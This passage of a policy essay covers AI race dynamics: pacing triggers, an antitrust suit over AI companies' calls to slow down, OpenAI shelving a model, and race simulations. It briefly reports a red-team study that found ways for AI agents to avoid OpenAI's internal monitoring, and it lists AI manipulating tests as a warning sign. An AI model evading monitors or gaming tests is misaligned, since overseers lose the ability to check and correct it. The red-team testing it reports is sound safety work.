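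Critics again objected that government intervention could protect the companies already in front. The objection is reasonable, since a limit on new capabilities would preserve the leaders' position as well as everyone's safety, but it doesn't show that the limit would be a bad idea. A leader is more likely to accept an arbiter that protects its position, so an agreement needs to serve the leaders' interests to some extent. The leaders' proposals are better judged by how much the leaders would give up under them.

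The calls for pacing didn't settle what would trigger a slowdown. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued that governments should agree on when to slow AI development instead of negotiating a permanent limit on its speed. She suggested warning signs such as a rapid increase in AI's share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in computing use. When the agreed signs appeared, developers would slow or pause certain kinds of work before anyone reached a dangerous ability. Both governments would have to believe that cheating was likely enough to be caught and had serious enough consequences to make compliance worthwhile.

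This would be easier for a leader to accept than an arbiter, because the leader would lose nothing until a warning sign appeared. But the leader would usually be the first to see the sign, in a model nobody outside the company had tested, and reporting it would trigger the limits on its own work.

### A lawsuit, and what the companies did next

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

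A lawsuit is only an allegation, and companies are generally free to ask the government for rules that would bind them all. The antitrust risk grows if they agree on the pace of development among themselves. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. So without government involvement, the companies may be unable to make a binding agreement that would show they meant what they said.

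Companies could still act separately. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was costly, because OpenAI earned nothing from the unreleased model while its competitors kept releasing theirs. But OpenAI held back only briefly, releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The UK AI Security Institute found that the successor could break into the institute's hardest simulated company network unaided.

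Shelving a model for failing a safety test also differs from pacing, which would limit even the models a company uses only internally. OpenAI could have kept using the shelved model to speed up its own research, so outsiders can't tell how much the decision slowed the company down.

OpenAI has let outsiders examine some of its internal work. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and OpenAI later extended the monitoring. The exercise exposed the company to embarrassment and gave competitors some information. But the findings concern OpenAI's safeguards and don't show how quickly it is making its models more capable.

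Spending is harder to interpret. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). More chips don't necessarily mean faster research, since Google could use them to serve customers or test for safety. But they make a later race faster, and Google would give up more by agreeing to limit how it uses them.

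A company would give clearer evidence of restraint if it cut the share of computing power it devotes to more capable models and let outside auditors check the cut. Slowing first would risk its lead, whereas calling for everyone to slow down together risks very little. The heads of the companies may believe what they said in September, but their actions since then are also consistent with wanting credit for caution while they continue to race.

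### What happens in simulated races?

Real leaders have never faced an offer of joint control over AI, so researchers have asked people to play them. The best-documented exercise is *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game that Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox introduced in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020). Teams act as governments and AI companies over several rounds. They choose which technologies to develop, negotiate, and can take secret actions, while facilitators decide the outcomes.

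*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, so they didn't regard a race as inevitable, but the agreements were often fragile. Races destabilised the simulated world, companies' interests clashed with those of their governments, and how well AI systems were secured against hackers often greatly affected who was ahead. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

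These results are facilitators' observations rather than findings from a controlled experiment. The designers decided how dangerous AI was in the game and how fast it improved. Players who expect to discuss cooperation afterwards may cooperate more than a president would, and losing has no real consequences for them. The exercise is more informative about how agreements break down than about how often real governments would make them. To learn about an arbiter, researchers could run the same scenario with and without one, varying the size of the lead and how reliable players believe the arbiter is.

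Computer simulations allow that kind of comparison, though they replace people with simple rules. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues simulated a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever developer is doing better. Each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them makes a developer *s* times as fast, but with probability *r* it suffers a disaster and loses everything. The first to finish gets the prize, and two developers that finish together split it.

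When the prize is large and close, the smaller rewards along the way hardly matter. If both developers are careful, each earns half the prize at the normal speed. If both skip precautions, each earns half the prize *s* times as fast, with probability 1 − r. Both therefore do better by being careful when

r > 1 − 1/s

But a reckless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster. Because of this, the population tends to settle on caution only when

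r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The two thresholds are 33% and 78% if skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and 50% and 83% if it makes a developer twice as fast. Between the thresholds, everyone would do better if all developers took precautions, yet most skip them. In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that skipped precautions. A real loss of control would also harm careful competitors, so the range in which developers need an agreement could be wider.

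Han and colleagues later let the simulated developers make voluntary agreements, in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022). Developers could promise to work safely, and those who broke the promise paid a penalty. This could produce safe behaviour without punishing everyone who moved quickly, which is an advantage where speed does more good than harm. The promises worked because the simulation assumed an enforcer who imposed the penalty. As of 2026, governments and companies have not begun to create one.
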